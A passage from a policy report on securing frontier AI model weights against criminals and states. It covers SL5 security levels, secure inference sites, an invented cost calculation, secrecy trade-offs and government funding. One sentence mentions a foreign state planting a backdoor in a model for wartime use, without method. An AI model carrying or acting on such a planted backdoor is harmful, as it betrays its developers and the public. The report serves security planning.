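Brundage would protect a few of the most important weights extremely well rather than lock up every AI system, and he imagines developers giving up more convenience for security as a model becomes more sensitive. The SL5 draft reserves its strictest rules for "covered models", which a company designates once they pass a capability threshold. *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's memo on national security policy, calls for protection "commensurate with national security risks". Google DeepMind's published security levels follow the same principle.

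This saves money and spares researchers restrictions on models that nobody would spend much to steal. But a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until after training, when the weights are already on the training cluster. If the right protection includes a building that takes three years to construct, a developer that waits for the test result before starting will not have that protection for three years. The SL5 Task Force hopes to cut the time needed to switch to six months or less. Even that may be slow, since Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months.

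One answer is to have a secure facility ready for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Nevo suggests small pilot facilities, funded or run by the government, that could run such models but not train them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies or governments can build SL5 sites of this kind today with proven technologies. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended.

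RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because their software is fixed and their connections are limited. A finished model could therefore get protection against state attackers sooner than the states-first argument implies, but a model that is still in training or serves millions of customers could not.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented figures helps to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a developer faces two risks each year:

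- Opportunists have a 30 percent chance of causing a $50 million loss, for example by locking a cluster for ransom. The expected loss is $15 million.
- States have a 3 percent chance of stealing the weights, which would cost the developer and the public $20 billion. The expected loss is $600 million.

States account for almost all of the expected loss, so it may seem obvious that the developer should begin with them. But the expected loss shows only how much harm there is to prevent, and the developer has to compare how much of it each purchase would prevent. The yearly saving from a purchase is

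fall in opportunists' chance × $50 million + fall in states' chance × $20 billion

Spending $10 million on basic security cuts opportunists' chance of success from 30 to 10 percent and states' chance from 3 to 2.7 percent. Spending the same sum on measures that hinder only states cuts the states' chance to 2.9 percent.

| $10 million spent on | Saving from opportunists | Saving from states | Total |
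|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | $10 million | $60 million | $70 million |
| State-specific measures | None | $20 million | $20 million |

The basics save more than three times as much. Of the $70 million they save, $60 million comes from making attacks harder for states, so even a developer concerned only with states should buy the basics first.

The same money plausibly buys less protection against states than against ordinary cybercriminals. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* describes securing an AI project against ordinary cybercriminals as difficult, and against states as extremely difficult. But nobody has measured the reductions in this example for a real developer.

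The order reverses once the basics are in place. Spending another $10 million on them might cut the opportunists' chance from 10 to 8 percent and the states' chance from 2.7 to 2.69 percent, which saves only $3 million in expected losses. If the state-specific measures still cut the states' chance by 0.1 percentage points, they save $20 million.

Small companies and suppliers are probably closer to the start of this example than OpenAI and Anthropic, which reviewers have reportedly placed at or just below SL3. Those two may already have made many of the cheap improvements, but an old account with a weak password would still be worth fixing first.

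Both purchases in the example save more than they cost, so a developer with $20 million to spend should make both. Frontier developers have far more than that and are more likely to run short of security engineers, or of researchers willing to accept new restrictions. The same comparison works if the $10 million stands for a year of a security team's time.

### How far the answer depends on the inputs

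Each row below changes one part of the original example.

| Change | Saved by basics | Saved by state-specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $20 million |
| A theft by a state costs $200 billion | $610 million | $200 million |
| Basics cut the states' chance only to 2.95 percent | $20 million | $20 million |
| Basics do not hinder states at all | $10 million | $20 million |
| State-specific measures cut the states' chance to 2.5 percent | $70 million | $100 million |
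| Criminals also have a 0.5 percent chance of publishing the weights, at a cost of $20 billion, and basics cut it to 0.2 percent | $130 million | $20 million |

The basics still come first if a state theft would do ten times as much harm. This holds for any amount of harm, as long as the basics reduce states' chance of success by more than the state-specific measures do. But the state-specific measures are only worth their $10 million cost if a theft would do at least $10 billion of harm.

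The order depends much more on how far the basics hinder a state. If the basics reduce the states' chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the two purchases are equally good. If they reduce it by less, the developer should plan for states first. Microsoft's experience with Midnight Blizzard suggests that the basics hinder a state, but they may barely hinder one that wants a particular company's weights enough to use zero-days and recruit an employee.

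The last row of the table gives the assumption that criminals do only modest harm, which favours planning for states first. Banerjee is not worried about less capable thieves, even if AI lets them steal weights, because states would be "worse and scarier". That is right if the main danger is a rival state gaining power, but if it is a terrorist with a copy of the model, a gang that publishes the weights may do more harm than an agency that keeps them secret. Stopping gangs is then valuable even if a state could still get in.

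### Orders that cannot wait

The calculation so far assumes that every measure works as soon as the developer pays for it, which is roughly true of login keys but not of buildings and chips.

Suppose a shielded building takes three years to complete and, once finished, cuts the states' chance by one percentage point, saving $200 million a year. The developer can pay a $10 million deposit to order it now, or spend that money on basics and order the building next year. Ordering a year later means one more year without the building, which costs $200 million, while delaying the basics by a year costs $70 million. The developer should therefore order the building first, even though it will provide no protection for three years.

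The developer may never need the building, perhaps because the model turns out less valuable than expected. Leaving aside the deposit, ordering early is still better if the chance of needing the building is above 35 percent, since 0.35 × $200 million = $70 million.

Few developers will face that exact choice, because one team negotiates with builders and chipmakers and another patches servers. A developer can usually sign the contract and fix its logins in the same month. The SL5 Task Force's position is therefore compatible with starting on the basics, as long as the developer doesn't wait to finish them before ordering anything with a long lead time.

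Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply this advice well below SL5. They suggest that any organisation likely to need their third level or higher within several years consider preparing its secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks.

### What strong security costs

The calculation also leaves out drawbacks that never appear in a security budget. Brundage thinks the largest is lost time. If fewer employees can use a model and fewer can read about its design, fewer people will spot problems or have ideas. He thinks a company whose closest competitor is only a few months behind could not sustain a measure that halved the speed of its research. Researchers who find the rules too annoying can also leave for that competitor.

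The cost of construction delays is easier to estimate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. The estimate is not specific to security, but if shielding caused such a delay, it would have to prevent at least $500 million of expected loss to cover that cost. If a theft would cause a $20 billion loss, shielding would have to lower the yearly chance of theft by half a percentage point for five years.

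A secure site is also hard to run. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that monitoring methods that suit an office network may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Shutting down a cluster to investigate an intruder also wastes expensive computing time, so operators will hesitate to do it.

Safety research may suffer more than other research because much of it involves testing the newest model in many ways and studying its inner workings.

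Secrecy can also keep outsiders from judging whether a model is safe. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers a company that secretly builds AGI, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects that only a few dozen people would decide whether the system is trustworthy, and that some of them would have strong reasons to believe it is. The secrecy may also fail against its intended target, as it did when the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

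Kokotajlo's compromise keeps the weights away from terrorists but makes the model's abilities public. Companies would publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. If each researcher had a 0.01 percent chance of losing a login to an attacker in a given year, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would. A stolen login would let the attacker question the model but not copy its weights, so distillation is a greater danger under this plan than weight theft.

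Security could also give leaders an excuse to keep power for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that chief executives or officials could demand sole access to the most capable systems "on security or productivity grounds". Security rules concentrate control if they bind only junior staff. But if every copy of the weights needs several people's approval and the chief executive cannot override them, the rule also makes it harder for the chief executive to misuse the model.

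*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* goes further than Kokotajlo's compromise and proposes making almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs public immediately. Its main aim is to improve decisions by governments and companies, and its second is to make abuses of power harder. Developers would give up the lead that secret methods provide. A developer that accepted the plan would have no reason to compartmentalise its ideas, but one that mainly feared a rival state would want to guard them closely.

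These objections apply much more strongly to guarding ideas than to guarding weights. A developer can limit outgoing data and ban spare copies of the weights without hiding what a model can do, but putting each research team in a separate compartment hides information from outsiders and from colleagues who might notice a mistake.

### If ideas leak or rivals catch up

Guarding weights is less useful if a rival can soon build an equally good model. Rosen and Covino put China about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who obtained a year's worth of methods could therefore get almost three times as much from the same chips, without stealing any weights.

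A theft does less harm when the lead is short. Suppose the $20 billion loss assumed a two-year lead and the harm is proportional to its length. With a lead of seven and a half months, the loss falls to about $6.3 billion. The basics would then save about $29 million. The state-specific measures would save about $6 million, which is less than those measures cost.

Brundage accepts that most ideas are too costly to guard but still thinks weights are worth protecting. Ideas are valuable because they help someone produce better weights or use them more effectively, and both require chips, which governments can control to some extent. He expects some weights will always be worth protecting very well, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train or were trained on very sensitive data.

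A lead of a few months may also be worth much more if AI is doing the research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that speeds up AI research fivefold. A rival that stole it could cover seven and a half months of ordinary progress in six weeks, if it had enough chips. The harm would then not be proportional to the length of the lead, and the $6.3 billion figure would be far too low.

Thiergart argues in *Security* that two countries have more reason to sabotage each other when their AI is equally good. As rivals catch up, a developer should therefore shift some of its effort from keeping the weights secret to making sure nobody has altered them. Several controls serve both purposes, including two-person approval and lists of approved software.

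### Who should pay?

The developer and the public share the $20 billion loss in the example. Suppose the developer bears only $1 billion of it. The basics then save the developer $13 million, and the state-specific measures save it $1 million. It will buy the basics, because they save more than their $10 million cost, but not the state-specific measures, even though these would save the developer and the public $20 million in total. The state-specific measures make commercial sense only if the developer bears at least half of the loss.

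In a starker example from Nevo, a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, and the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. He adds that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it spends heavily on security while its competitors do not. Even a company whose managers want to protect the public therefore has reason to limit its security spending.

A government can close the gap by paying for security or by requiring it. A rule that applies to every frontier developer removes the disadvantage, and it makes the companies that create the risk pay for reducing it. Subsidies suit work that every developer can share, because no single company would capture all the benefits and each would probably spend too little on it. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to support research on confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a chip processes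 it. He also wants them to support free, well-documented software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it.

Governments can also provide help that a company cannot buy. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, U.S. Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. Private testers cannot lawfully use many of these methods. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its industry partnerships to AI developers and data centres to help them detect threats. IAPS proposes that companies report near misses as well as breaches to governments, which would give them declassified warnings in return.

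The most expensive proposal is Nevo's full-scale SL5 data centre, which the government would own and public-private partnerships would run, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. On the invented figures, a developer with the basics in place has an expected loss from state attacks of $540 million a year. If a $20 billion site removed that risk completely, it would take 37 years to pay for itself with one developer and about six years with six. The payback would be faster if only the extra cost of security were counted, as it should be, because developers need data centres anyway. The site makes much more sense as a shared facility, or if a theft would do far more than $20 billion of harm. However, sharing would put several leading models under one roof and give the government more control over them, which would add to concerns about concentrated power.

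Cheaper incentives may work for ordinary sites. Thiergart suggested in *Security* that governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach a certain security level. Speed may be a stronger reward, since getting a data centre running quickly matters more than energy costs or tax incentives in the Carnegie Endowment's model. If a government let a highly secure 100-megawatt site connect to the grid a year early, that could be worth around $500 million to its owner. The government would pay little directly, but other projects might wait longer for their connections.

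Rewards and requirements both need an agreed standard, and American agencies have begun work on one. In July 2026, NIST (2026) held a workshop with sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data centre security. The same month it published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that looks for gaps in current protection and makes basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), thinks the draft's expectations may become part of federal purchasing rules. Developers that want government contracts would then have a commercial reason to meet those expectations.
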